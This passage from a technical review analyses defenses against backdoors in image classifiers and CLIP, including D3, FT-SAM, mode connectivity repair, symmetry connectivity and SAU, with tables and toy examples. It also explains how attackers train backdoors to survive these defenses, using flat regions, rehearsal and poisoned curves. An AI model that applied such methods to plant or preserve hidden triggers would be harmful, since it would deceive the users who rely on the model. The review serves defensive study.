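The distance is therefore largest when the product s · s₀ is smallest, so D3 in effect rotates the last layer away from its old direction. FST reduces the same product, and the supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* presents it as a special case of D3 with ε = 0 and the negative product as the distance. When the size of the weights is fixed, both distances rank candidate weights in the same order, so D3 in its default form is close to FST with a different balance between distance and clean loss.

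### Results, accuracy and the missing retuning test

Wei and colleagues compared D3 with eight defenses on seven attacks, including a low-frequency attack (LF) whose trigger is a smooth pattern. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, with 5% of the training set as clean images. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the rest.

| Defense | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR on one attack |
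|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.04 | 96.91 | 99.92 (Blended) |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.09 | 38.86 | 96.11 (Blended) |
| Fine-pruning | 91.75 | 52.31 | 99.26 (Blended) |
| Neural attention distillation | 91.81 | 37.20 | 97.69 (Blended) |
| ANP | 90.69 | 32.84 | 84.88 (Blended) |
| Neural Cleanse | 90.57 | 29.96 | 99.92 (Blended) |
| I-BAU | 87.50 | 19.52 | 50.53 (Blended) |
| FT-SAM | 92.46 | 3.91 | 11.61 (Blended) |
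| SAU | 89.91 | 1.04 | 1.84 (SIG) |
| D3 | 91.93 | 0.46 | 1.31 (LF) |

D3 has the lowest average ASR, and its clean accuracy is two points higher than SAU's, the only defense with a comparable ASR. D3's average accuracy is also higher than the backdoored models'. The increase comes from three attacks, mainly SIG, which had reduced the backdoored model's accuracy to 84.48%. On BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA, D3 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

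D3 lowered accuracy more on some other networks. On VGG-19, accuracy for BadNets fell from 90.42% to 87.33%. On Tiny ImageNet with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), accuracy fell by 1.8 to 2.8 points on six attacks, even though Wei and colleagues doubled the share of clean images and changed λ and ε. They call the trade-off between accuracy and ASR a current limitation.

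That trade-off is hard for a defender to manage. On Blended, raising λ from 10 to 40 improved clean accuracy from 92.29% to 92.78% but raised ASR from 0.22% to 23.36%. A defender with only clean images would see the half-point gain but not the returning backdoor. A λ of 40 is well within the range of 10 to 100 that Wei and colleagues recommend for complex tasks.

D3 also suppressed the backdoors when applied to any one of ten layers of the network, though accuracy fell more with the middle layers. This suggests that D3 doesn't depend on the last layer, but it leaves open whether distance itself suppresses the backdoors. Forcing any layer to change also forces the rest of the network to relearn the clean task around it, and this relearning could disrupt the backdoor instead.

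Wei and colleagues report no retuning test of D3 in the paper or its supplement. This is a serious gap because D3 is similar to FST, whose models also had a very low ASR until retuning restored their backdoors. D3 may do better, since its penalty can change the earlier layers too, but an ASR of 0.46% doesn't show that the backdoor would stay removed after retuning.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

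FT-SAM applies sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to the clean images and doesn't measure distance from w₀ at all. Its objective is

minimize over w: the highest clean loss at w + e, over all shifts e with ‖e / |w|‖ ≤ ρ

Unlike standard SAM, it divides each weight's shift by the weight's size, |w|, so large weights can move farther. To first order, the worst shift for weight i is proportional to wᵢ² · gᵢ, where gᵢ is its gradient. If two weights have the same gradient and one is ten times as large, the larger one shifts a hundred times as far.

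*Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* proposes FT-SAM, which aims to shrink large weights because the neurons most involved in the backdoor tended to have them. FT-SAM shrank the weights of those neurons the most, whereas plain fine-tuning left them nearly unchanged. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.47% after FT-SAM and 38.81% after plain fine-tuning, with about the same clean accuracy.

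FT-SAM may work by carrying the model out of a region where the backdoor is active, or by shrinking an unusually strong signal from a few neurons. Either way, it doesn't fully remove the backdoor, since retuning usually restores it.

### Backdoors trained into flat regions

If plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM succeed by leaving the backdoor region, an attacker who makes that region wider should defeat them. If b starts at 10 in the toy model and falls by 1 for each unit the weights move, fine-tuning that moves them 8 units lowers b to 2, which disables the backdoor. In a flatter version where b falls by only 0.1 per unit, the same fine-tuning lowers it only to 9.2. This flatness would also slow retuning if it extended past the region's boundary, so a backdoor that is hard to remove isn't necessarily easy to restore.

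Pham and colleagues built backdoors of this kind, assuming an attacker who controls the whole training process. They trained the network so that weights near the final ones also keep the backdoor. A second stage simulated the defense by continuing training on clean images while preserving the backdoor. ASR fell to nearly zero along the line from an ordinary BadNets model to its fine-tuned version, but stayed high along the whole line with the new training.

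Their experiments with each ingredient removed are the most informative for the question of cause. The table gives ASR in percent after three defenses, for BadNets on CIFAR-10:

| How the backdoor was trained | Plain fine-tuning, rate 0.005 | Plain fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | FT-SAM, rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.08 | 1.79 | 2.50 |
| Flatness only | 28.60 | 3.14 | 99.99 |
| Rehearsal only | 96.31 | 40.52 | 6.13 |
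| Flatness and rehearsal | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Flatness alone defeats FT-SAM completely but barely hinders plain fine-tuning at the higher rate. This suggests that FT-SAM has nothing left to do, because the attacker used the same kind of optimizer. If flat regions simply took longer to leave, plain fine-tuning should have failed too. The model may already be as flat as FT-SAM would make it, or its backdoor may no longer rely on neurons with unusually large weights. Pham and colleagues use large weights to explain why FT-SAM succeeds against backdoors trained without flatness. Measuring those weights in the flat models would help decide between the two possibilities.

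Rehearsal has the opposite pattern, protecting the backdoor from plain fine-tuning but hardly at all from FT-SAM. Fine-tuning may stall here simply because the network has already trained on clean images for many epochs, so more of them change it little. Pham and colleagues did find much smaller gradients early in fine-tuning for models trained with both ingredients. With smaller gradients, the weights move less, which would preserve a backdoor even in a narrow region.

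*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a wider range of defenses on ordinary BadNets and on the version from Pham and colleagues. The table shows ASR in percent on CIFAR-10. Its last two defenses each select a network from a curve trained on clean images.

| Defense | Ordinary, 5% poisoning | Flat, 5% | Ordinary, 1% | Flat, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
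| None | 88.74 | 93.48 | 74.73 | 88.64 |
| FT-SAM | 3.50 | 60.03 | 1.57 | 59.58 |
| ANP | 0.02 | 51.63 | 0.04 | 81.48 |
| I-BAU | 0.92 | 27.06 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.17 | 1.13 | 2.29 | 31.77 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.01 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| SAU | 1.74 | 0.60 | 2.06 | 1.01 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 7.62 | 91.82 | 18.06 | 86.11 |
| Two-stage symmetry connectivity | 1.90 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.93 |

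At 5% poisoning, FT-SAM leaves an ASR of 3.50% on the ordinary backdoor and 60.03% on the flat one. So even with the same trigger and poisoning rate, how the attacker trains the model affects whether FT-SAM works. This is stronger evidence than a curve between two finished models, because it comes from an intervention.

The intervention changes more than flatness, though. The "flat" models also went through rehearsal, and their clean accuracy can differ before any defense. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs, the Blended model at 1% poisoning had an accuracy of 84.90% with ordinary training and 72.68% with the flat version. FT-SAM failed on both, leaving an ASR of 82.00% on the ordinary model and 92.69% on the flat one, so flatness can't be the only reason it fails.

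The other rows are also evidence against a general trap. Neural Cleanse and SAU, which train against reconstructed triggers or adversarial perturbations, did as well on the flat CIFAR-10 backdoors as on the ordinary ones. Their losses respond to something like the trigger, which a loss on clean images does not. SAU was less reliable on ImageNet100, where its ASR on Blended at 1% poisoning was 0.53% for the ordinary backdoor and 39.29% for the flat one.

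Wei and colleagues varied flatness by degrees. They trained backdoors with a sharpness-aware optimizer and increased its budget, the size of the shifts that the backdoor had to withstand. These are ASRs in percent, with the ordinary backdoors from their main comparison alongside:

| Defense | BadNets, ordinary | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Blended, ordinary | Budget 1 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
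| Plain fine-tuning | 1.48 | 26.30 | 71.24 | 96.11 | 71.80 | 82.17 |
| FT-SAM | 2.28 | 17.74 | 54.79 | 11.61 | 72.71 | 91.93 |
| FST | not given | 1.43 | 4.01 | not given | 3.56 | 12.64 |
| D3 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 2.74 |

For BadNets, the ASR after plain fine-tuning and after FT-SAM rises with the budget, as the account predicts. For Blended, plain fine-tuning left a higher ASR on the ordinary backdoor than on any of the flat ones, which doesn't fit the account. The budget is only a training setting, and Wei and colleagues don't report how flat the resulting models were.

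D3 kept ASR below 3% throughout, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the method moving the weights away from the backdoored ones. FST, which acts on the same layer, also kept ASR far lower than the other fine-tuning methods did. But FST fails under retuning even without flat training, so a low ASR here doesn't prove that either method removed the flat backdoor.

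## Repair along trained curves: mode connectivity repair and weight symmetry

FT-SAM and distance-driven detoxification each train one network and keep its final weights. Mode connectivity repair instead trains a curve of networks on clean images and keeps one from between the curve's endpoints. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for a user who has a small set of clean images and two downloaded models that may both contain a backdoor.

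### Keeping a network from the middle of a curve

The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the two networks as the fixed ends of a quadratic Bézier curve, which has one adjustable point.
2. Train the adjustable point on the clean images for 100 epochs, so that networks all along the curve classify them well.
3. Keep the network at some t between the ends.

No step uses the trigger or is designed to raise backdoor loss. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on pairs of networks trained on the same poisoned data, in which 10% of the images had a white block in the lower right corner. The ASR was close to 100% at both ends of the curve and close to zero over most of its length. The table compares the networks they kept with plain fine-tuning on the same images. All results are percentages. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

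| Network and dataset | Clean images | Curve: clean accuracy | Curve: ASR | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88 | 1.1 | 84 | 1.5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77 | 3.3 | 74 | 1.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 87 | 0.6 | 85 | 0.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77 | 2.3 | 83 | 20 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 2,500 | 96 | 2.5 | 96 | 14 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 250 | 89 | 4.3 | 89 | 63 |

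On CIFAR-10 with VGG, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the curve did but left accuracy slightly lower. The curve had a clear advantage on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet when clean images were scarce. With 250 images on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, however, the curve's accuracy was six points below fine-tuning's, contrary to Zhao and colleagues' claim that the curve keeps more accuracy.

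For VGG on CIFAR-10, the repaired network is the point on the curve at t = 0.1. The Bézier formula multiplies the first backdoored network's weights by 0.81, the adjustable point's by 0.18 and the second backdoored network's by 0.01, then adds them. A network can therefore consist mostly of backdoored weights and still have an ASR of 1.1%, if the adjustable point moves it in the right direction.

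A defender can't measure the ASR, so they have to choose t another way. Zhao and colleagues suggest moving along the curve until accuracy is 6 points below that of the end models, or 10 points when the defender can only estimate accuracy from the small clean set. With 2,500 clean images, the networks in the table lost less accuracy than this.

### Why it worked the first time

In the first of two analyses, Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 variants of a backdoored network by adding random noise to its weights, with noise about as large as the difference between the two end models. The variants had low clean accuracy and a high ASR, so random noise is unlikely to produce a network with high clean accuracy and a low ASR. However, a network that assigned every image to the attacker's class would have 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ASR of 100%. The noisy VGG networks are not far from that,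 with clean accuracy of 21% to 24% and an ASR of 91% to 97%. The noise may simply have broken them, in which case we can't infer much from their high ASR about how well the backdoor resists changes to the weights.

The second analysis compares input gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The input gradients of networks on the curve resembled those of the end models more closely on clean images than on triggered ones. This confirms that the curve changed the response to the trigger more than the response to clean images, but it doesn't explain why training on clean images has this effect. In a separate, more useful check, networks away from the ends of the curve assigned triggered images to their true classes about as accurately as they did clean images, so they had recovered the correct answer as well as no longer giving the attacker's.

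This is probably because the networks at the two ends of the curve were trained separately. Both had learned the same trigger, but presumably with different neurons, so mixing their weights would disrupt both the backdoor and the clean task. Training the curve on clean images then restores only the clean task.

### Where repair fails

Most defenders have only one suspect model, so Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy on the clean images and connecting it to the original. In their CIFAR-10 test, fine-tuning on 2,000 images was enough to disable the trigger in the copy, so the curve wasn't needed to remove the backdoor. With 250 images, the trigger stopped working at t = 0.25 on the curve, but the network there was less accurate than the fine-tuned copy.

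Peng and colleagues tested this one-model version against a wider range of attacks, using 5% of the training images as clean data. They trained each curve for 200 epochs and kept the network at t = 0.4. The table gives ASR in percent on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | 10% poisoning: before → after repair | 5% poisoning: before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.88 → 2.01 | 88.74 → 7.62 |
| WaNet | 96.92 → 0.71 | 85.50 → 20.83 |
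| SIG | 97.43 → 1.33 | 95.06 → 95.82 |
| LC | 99.68 → 12.82 | 98.33 → 99.94 |
| Input-aware | 88.34 → 60.84 | 90.20 → 95.49 |
| SSBA | 97.07 → 88.49 | 94.91 → 92.06 |
| LF | 99.28 → 94.66 | 98.03 → 97.32 |
| Blended | 99.78 → 97.87 | 99.61 → 99.01 |

The original test used a patch trigger at 10% poisoning, which is one of the easiest cases here. At 5%, repair had almost no effect on Blended and SSBA, and it slightly raised the ASR for three other attacks. On ImageNet100 with LC at 1% poisoning, it raised the ASR from 32.97% to 76.75%. Clean accuracy does not reveal these failures. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, it fell by less than half a point or rose for every attack that repair failed to remove.

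Repair succeeded against SIG and LC at 10% poisoning but failed completely at 5%. Both attacks poison only images of the attacker's target class, and each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the training set. At 10% poisoning, the network therefore trains on no unaltered images of that class, and its clean accuracy is only about 84%. This leaves it a lot to learn during clean fine-tuning, which probably moves the weights far enough to disturb the backdoor. At 5%, it has little left to learn. Lubana and colleagues saw the same contrast in their box experiments.

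Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to the fine-tuned copy being in the same loss basin as the original. When they plotted the loss around the curve for an SSBA backdoor, the backdoor loss stayed low along the whole curve. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) explain in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* that a straight low-loss path between two networks usually requires that they shared early training or that their neurons have been reordered to match. A fine-tuned copy meets the first condition because it shares all of the original's training.

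### A permutation of two neurons

Reordering can also do the opposite and move a copy of the network far away. For example, take a network with two inputs: p, which is 1 when the picture shows the true class, and q, which is 1 when the trigger is present. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = p and h₂ = q, and two scores:

true class = 4 · h₁, attacker's class = 10 · h₂

On a triggered image the scores are 4 and 10, as in the toy model, so the backdoor works. Now swap the neurons, so that h₁ = q and h₂ = p, and swap the connections that leave them:

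true class = 4 · h₂, attacker's class = 10 · h₁

The scores are the same for every possible input, but all eight weights have changed. Four changed by 1, two by 4 and two by 10, so the distance between the networks is √(4 · 1 + 2 · 16 + 2 · 100), or about 15.4.

| Change to the original network | Distance moved | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the attacker's output weight from 10 to 3.5 | 6.5 | 0% |
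| Lower it from 10 to 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Swap the two neurons | 15.4 | 100% |

The swapped copy is the farthest away and the only one with a working backdoor, which needs no retuning because nothing has suppressed it. Distance alone therefore doesn't show that a backdoor has been removed. A defense that selected networks only for large distance and low clean loss would rank the swapped copy above a network whose backdoor is gone. Distance-driven detoxification is unlikely to reach the swapped copy, since it starts at the backdoored weights and would have to pass through networks that do badly on clean images, but its objective doesn't rule out such a solution.

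Matching the neurons before measuring corrects this particular error, because the swapped copy is then at distance zero.

The swap is consistent with the explanation of Min and colleagues, because their purified models started from the backdoored weights and fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder neurons. But it implies that "too close to the backdoored model" has to mean close in the directions that affect the model's response to the trigger.

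Weight symmetry also makes barriers harder to interpret. Halfway along the straight line between the original and the swapped copy, both neurons respond equally to picture and trigger, with h₁ = h₂ = (p + q)/2. The true class scores 2 · (h₁ + h₂) and the attacker's class 5 · (h₁ + h₂), so the network at this midpoint assigns even clean images to the attacker's class. The original and the swapped copy therefore have a barrier between them even though they compute the same function, which is why the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues counts only barriers that remain after reordering the neurons.

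### How mixed neurons expose the backdoor

The broken network at the halfway point is useful to a defender. In the original network, the trigger's neuron is inactive on clean images, so the attacker's output weight of 10 has no effect on clean loss and clean training never changes it. A fine-tuned copy has the trigger's neuron in the same position, and so does every mixture of the two networks. A curve trained between them on clean images can therefore keep the backdoor at every point.

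Halfway to the swapped copy, clean images activate both neurons, so their score for the attacker's class is too high and clean training has to reduce it. Suppose training changes only the output weights, and lowers the weight for the attacker's class from 5 to 1. A clean image then scores 2 for the true class and 1 for the attacker's class. A triggered image scores 4 for the true class and 2 for the attacker's, so correcting the clean images has also disabled the trigger.

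Training the first layer as well could separate the two signals again, so the same result isn't guaranteed in a real network. The example only shows how clean images can come to affect a backdoor that they normally leave unchanged. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) gives some support from the opposite case, in which the networks are matched. It found that matching the neurons of two networks before training a curve between them makes the activations along the curve more similar, so a curve between mismatched networks should preserve less of what they have in common.

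### Two-stage symmetry connectivity

Two-stage symmetry connectivity, the defense that Peng and colleagues built on permutation, needs one backdoored model and a small clean set. Each round goes as follows:

1. Copy the current network. In each layer, reorder the copy's neurons so that its activations on the clean images differ as much as possible, position by position, from the original's. An assignment algorithm finds the best order. The copy's output doesn't change.
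2. Train a Bézier curve between the network and its reordered copy on the clean images, and take the network at t = 0.4.
3. Reorder that network's neurons to match the starting network as closely as possible.
4. Train a second curve from the starting network to the matched one, again on clean images, and take the network at t = 0.4.
5. Fine-tune it for five epochs at a very low learning rate, and use the result to start the next round.

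Backdoor loss rises sharply along the first curve, but clean loss rises too, because the endpoints are so badly matched. The second curve recovers accuracy. Along it, backdoor loss rises gradually from the starting network, while clean loss stays much lower than on the first curve. One round was often not enough, and Peng and colleagues recommend three for image classifiers. Backdoors planted with little poisoned data tended to need all three.

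They chose t = 0.4 and three rounds by comparing the average ASR and accuracy over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, which a defender couldn't do. But they used the same values for every attack, poisoning rate and dataset in their tests of image classifiers. This makes their results easier to reproduce in practice than those of path-aware minimization, whose step size Min and colleagues set separately for different attacks.

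### Results and the cost in accuracy

The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning.

| Attack | ASR after mode connectivity repair | ASR after two-stage symmetry connectivity | Clean accuracy, backdoored → after two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.01 | 10.53 | 93.66 → 90.14 |
| SSBA | 92.06 | 2.18 | 93.27 → 89.43 |
| LF | 97.32 | 3.78 | 93.36 → 88.50 |
| LC | 99.94 | 2.38 | 93.31 → 90.04 |
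| SIG | 95.82 | 2.19 | 93.29 → 90.39 |
| Input-aware | 95.49 | 5.07 | 91.51 → 90.40 |
| WaNet | 20.83 | 1.34 | 91.76 → 90.46 |
| Narcissus | 86.64 | 14.48 | 93.72 → 91.35 |

Permutation makes a large difference, but the comparison is uneven because the two-stage method trains six curves and mode connectivity repair trains one. On 2,500 clean images, six curves of 200 epochs amount to about 60 passes over the full training set. Repeating mode connectivity repair for three rounds would have been a fairer control. Still, the extra training doesn't explain the whole difference. Peng and colleagues show that the first curve of the first round, which gets the same amount of training as mode connectivity repair, already lowers the ASR faster as t approaches the middle.

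Peng and colleagues count an ASR below 15% as a success. By that standard, the method succeeded against every attack they tried on image classifiers, though only barely against Narcissus, where the ASR was 14.48%. The standard is generous, because an ASR of 10.53% on Blended means the trigger still works on about one image in ten. Min and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.90% on Blended for a network that was never backdoored, though their trigger may differ in strength.

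The two-stage method reduces clean accuracy more on ImageNet100. For the 15 backdoored models that started above 83%, clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points on average. In the worst case, Blended at 1% poisoning, it fell from 84.90% to 75.88%. FT-SAM kept 83.86% on the same model but failed to remove the backdoor, while the two-stage method lowered the ASR to 6.35%. A model with no backdoor lost less accuracy, going from 84.32% to 81.44%, which is relevant to owners who purify models without knowing whether they have backdoors.

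Because the curves require only the original training loss, the method also works on image encoders trained without class labels. Peng and colleagues used about 120,000 captioned photographs to purify a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. On STL10, one downstream dataset, the ASR of a classifier trained on the encoder's features fell from 99.33% to 0.67%, while mode connectivity repair left it at 99.86%. However, the purified encoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, which it classified without further training, fell from 69.95% to 41.59%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the photographs used for purification were too unlike those images.

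### Attackers who expect the curve

An attacker who knows the defender will train a curve can try to backdoor the curve itself. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by training two networks and the curve between them on poisoned data, then giving the defender only the two networks. The attacker's curve had an ASR above 95% along its whole length. The defender then trained a new curve between the same networks on clean images, and roughly the middle half of it was free of the backdoor. With 2,500 images, the network the defender kept from this curve had an ASR of 3.8%. Plain fine-tuning reached 4.1%, so this backdoor was easy to remove even without a curve.

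Peng and colleagues tried a similar attack on the two-stage method. The attacker starts from a backdoored network and a reordered copy, trains a curve between them on poisoned data, and releases the network at one end. After purification, the ASR was at most 7.26% on CIFAR-10 and 9.61% on ImageNet100. They suggest this is because clean training pulls the defender's curve away from the attacker's, and because the defender may find a different reordering from the one the attacker prepared for.

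On CIFAR-10, the adapted Blended backdoor ended at 7.26%, lower than the 10.53% for the ordinary one, so the adaptation seems to have given the attacker no advantage there. This is encouraging, but the test was not severe, because the adapted attack targets only the first curve. An attacker who simulated the second curve and the later rounds might do better.

### What the theorem about loss does not prove

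Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about three networks, A, B and C. It concerns the average loss along a curve from A to B and along a curve from A to C. Suppose that in every layer the activations of A are at least as close to those of B as to those of C, and that corresponding weights have equal size. Then there are upper bounds on the two losses such that

loss(A to B) ≤ U(A, B), loss(A to C) ≤ U(A, C), and U(A, B) ≤ U(A, C)

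A reordering that pushes the activations apart therefore gives a higher upper bound than a reordering that matches them. Peng and colleagues apply this to backdoor loss and conclude that the curve from the first reordering should produce a more robust network.

But an upper bound limits only how high a loss can be, so with bounds of 3 and 50, both losses could still be 0.01. As stated, the theorem is also very easy to satisfy, because any number larger than an upper bound is also an upper bound. Proving that the backdoor disappears would require a lower bound on backdoor loss that is above the level at which the trigger still works.

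The simulated attacker is a practical counterexample. Its curve joins a backdoored network to what began as a reordered copy, and backdoor loss is low along the whole curve. A backdoor can therefore survive everywhere between badly matched ends. The defender, however, trains the curve on clean images alone, and the theorem doesn't model that training.

The same ordering applies to clean loss, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge when they introduce the second curve to lower it again. An argument that treats clean and triggered images alike can't explain why clean loss recovers while backdoor loss stays high. The algorithm also chooses the reordering on clean images, whereas the theorem can bound backdoor loss only if the activations are far apart on triggered ones. Because of these gaps in the theory, the case for the method depends on its measured results.

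### The way back to the backdoor

Peng and colleagues report no retuning test in the paper or its appendices. All their results are attack success rates measured right after purification, and for other methods, such rates did not predict how well they held up under retuning.

In every round, the second curve runs from the starting network to the purified one, and clean loss stays fairly low along it while the ASR falls. In reverse, the same curve restores the backdoor and improves clean accuracy. Joined end to end, the three rounds' curves lead back to the original model, except for small gaps where the network was fine-tuned between curves. This route is a specific reason to test whether retuning restores the backdoor, but its existence doesn't mean that retuning would follow it, since curved low-loss paths join almost any two good networks. A retuning test with a never-backdoored control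 would show how much more easily the purified network regains the backdoor than the control learns it.

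## Shared adversarial unlearning

Two-stage symmetry connectivity disrupts the backdoor by moving the weights, without looking for the trigger. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) instead searches for changes to images that act like the trigger, and trains the model to stop responding to them as the backdoored model does. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, based the method on a link between backdoors and adversarial examples. (Two of them later developed distance-driven detoxification.)

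### Triggers among the adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered by an adversarial perturbation, so a triggered image is one if the trigger is small enough. A defender who searches for adversarial examples of a backdoored model can therefore find changes that activate the backdoor without ever having seen the trigger.

Most adversarial examples are unrelated to the backdoor, though, and training a model to resist all of them lowers its accuracy. I-BAU narrows the search by assuming that one change works on many images, which suits a fixed patch better than a trigger that differs from image to image. SAU searches separately for each image and narrows the search by comparing the backdoored model, which stays frozen, with the current model, which starts as a copy of it and changes during training.

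An adversarial example is shared if both models assign it to the same wrong class. The table shows three altered versions of a stop sign picture, for a backdoor whose target class is "speed limit". It lists each model's probabilities for "stop", "speed limit" and "yield", in that order.

| Altered picture | Backdoored model | Current model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5%, 90%, 5% | 20%, 70%, 10% | Both answer "speed limit" (shared) |
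| B | 80%, 10%, 10% | 20%, 10%, 70% | Only the current model is wrong |
| C | 5%, 90%, 5% | 20%, 10%, 70% | Both are wrong, with different answers |

Only A could show that the backdoor still works. The backdoored model classifies B correctly, so B doesn't activate the backdoor. C may well contain something like the trigger, but the current model no longer predicts the attacker's target label.

### Bounding the backdoor risk

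Wei and colleagues turn this reasoning into an upper bound on backdoor risk, which is the ASR of the current model on the defender's images. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a set of permitted changes, and assume that it includes the change the trigger makes to each image. Adversarial risk is the share of images for which at least one permitted change causes an error. Since the trigger is one of these changes, backdoor risk can't exceed adversarial risk.
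2. Consider the images on which the trigger fools the backdoored model. If the trigger also fools the current model, both give the attacker's class, so the triggered image is a shared example. For these images, it is enough to count shared examples.
3. On the remaining images, the trigger fails in the backdoored model, so comparing the two models doesn't help. Count every adversarial example here.
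4. The combined count includes every image on which the backdoor still works, but leaves out many ordinary adversarial examples. It therefore lies between backdoor risk and adversarial risk.

A defender can't compute this count, because it requires the trigger and the target class. Wei and colleagues replace it with shared risk, the share of all clean images for which a permitted change produces a shared example. They also bound the error from the replacement. With ten equally common classes, their results imply

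backdoor risk ≤ shared risk / 0.9 + (1 − ASR of the backdoored model)

The last term is 0.08 percentage points for a backdoor with an original ASR of 99.92%, but 10.27 points for one with an original ASR of 89.73%. In the second case, the trigger could still work on about a tenth of the images even if shared risk fell to zero.

The bound motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its result in practice. Shared risk depends on the worst permitted change for each image, which a short search can miss. The bound also covers only whether the trigger works now, not how easily retuning could restore the backdoor.

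### The inner search

SAU alternates between searching for shared examples and updating the current model. The search may change each pixel value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it tries to maximize

search score = λ · error term − disagreement term

The error term is the average cross-entropy loss of the two models under the correct label, so it is high when both are wrong. The disagreement term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and at most 0.69. Wei and colleagues set λ to 0.01. The table gives the scores for the stop sign and for an unaltered picture to which both models assign probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%.

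| Picture | Error term | Disagreement term | Score, λ = 0.01 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shared) | 2.30 | 0.035 | −0.012 | 0.196 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.223 | −0.214 | −0.131 |
| C | 2.30 | 0.376 | −0.353 | −0.146 |
| Unaltered | 0.11 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

The shared example scores well above B and C at both settings. At λ = 0.01, the unaltered picture scores slightly higher than the shared example, because perfect agreement on the right answer outweighs slightly imperfect agreement on the wrong one. At λ = 0.1, the shared example scores highest.

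The search takes only five steps, so it may not reach the highest score. Each step moves every pixel value by 0.2 in the direction that raises the score, then limits the total change to 0.2. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the disagreement term is zero everywhere and only the error term guides the search.

### The outer update

The update lowers the sum of the clean loss and an unlearning loss:

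unlearning loss = −ln(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the current model assigns to the backdoored model's answer on the altered image. The loss applies only when that answer is wrong. For picture A, p is 0.70 and the loss is 1.20.

If training changes the current model's probabilities on A to 85%, 10% and 5%, the model answers "stop" and the loss falls to 0.11. If they change to 5%, 10% and 85%, the model wrongly answers "yield", but the loss is still 0.11, because the unlearning loss only requires the current model to differ from the backdoored one. The clean loss favors correct answers, but only on unaltered images.

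On picture A, the gradient pushes the score for "speed limit" down with a strength of 0.70. It pushes the other two classes up in proportion to their current probabilities, so "stop", at 20%, is pushed up by 0.47 and "yield", at 10%, by 0.23. If those probabilities were swapped, "yield" would receive the larger push. The update can therefore redirect a triggered image to a third class instead of restoring the correct answer.

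### Results in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested SAU on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, with two kinds of network and up to seven attacks. The defender had 5% of the training images as clean data. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 variant at 10% poisoning. The last column shows how often the purified model gives a triggered image its true label.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after | Triggered images classified correctly |
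|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 → 89.31 | 95.03 → 1.53 | 88.81 |
| Blended | 93.47 → 90.96 | 99.92 → 6.14 | 64.89 |
| Input-aware | 90.67 → 91.59 | 98.26 → 1.27 | 88.54 |
| LF | 93.19 → 90.32 | 99.28 → 4.18 | 81.54 |
| SIG | 84.48 → 88.56 | 98.27 → 1.67 | 57.96 |
| SSBA | 92.88 → 90.84 | 97.86 → 1.79 | 85.83 |
| WaNet | 91.25 → 91.26 | 89.73 → 1.02 | 90.28 |
| Average | 91.04 → 90.41 | 96.91 → 2.51 | 79.69 |

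These were strong results for 2023. On the same network at 5% poisoning, SAU again left an average ASR of 2.51%, while I-BAU, the next best of the six other defenses, left 13.50%. On VGG-19 at 10% poisoning, the figures were 3.92% for SAU and 44.48% for I-BAU. SAU also worked against attacks that map each class to the next one instead of to a single target, because its search doesn't assume a target class.

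A model can have a low ASR and still react to the trigger, as the last column of the table shows. After SAU, only 1.67% of SIG images went to the attacker's class, but about 40% went to some other wrong class. SIG and Blended alter the whole image, so that damage could cause some of the errors. BadNets adds only a small patch and leaves most of the image intact, yet on VGG-19 the SAU model classified only 32.77% of BadNets images correctly, compared with 86.71% of clean images, with an ASR of 0.08%. After Neural Cleanse purified the same backdoored network, it classified 88.01% of the triggered images correctly, so the patch doesn't hide what they show. The SAU model evidently still reacted strongly to the trigger, which the unlearning loss allows.

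SAU also failed to remove the backdoor in some settings. On VGG-19 at 5% poisoning, it lowered the ASR of SIG only from 96.76% to 73.47%. On Tiny ImageNet with the ResNet-18 variant, it left the ASR of LF at 44.27% with 5% poisoning and didn't remove WaNet with 10%.

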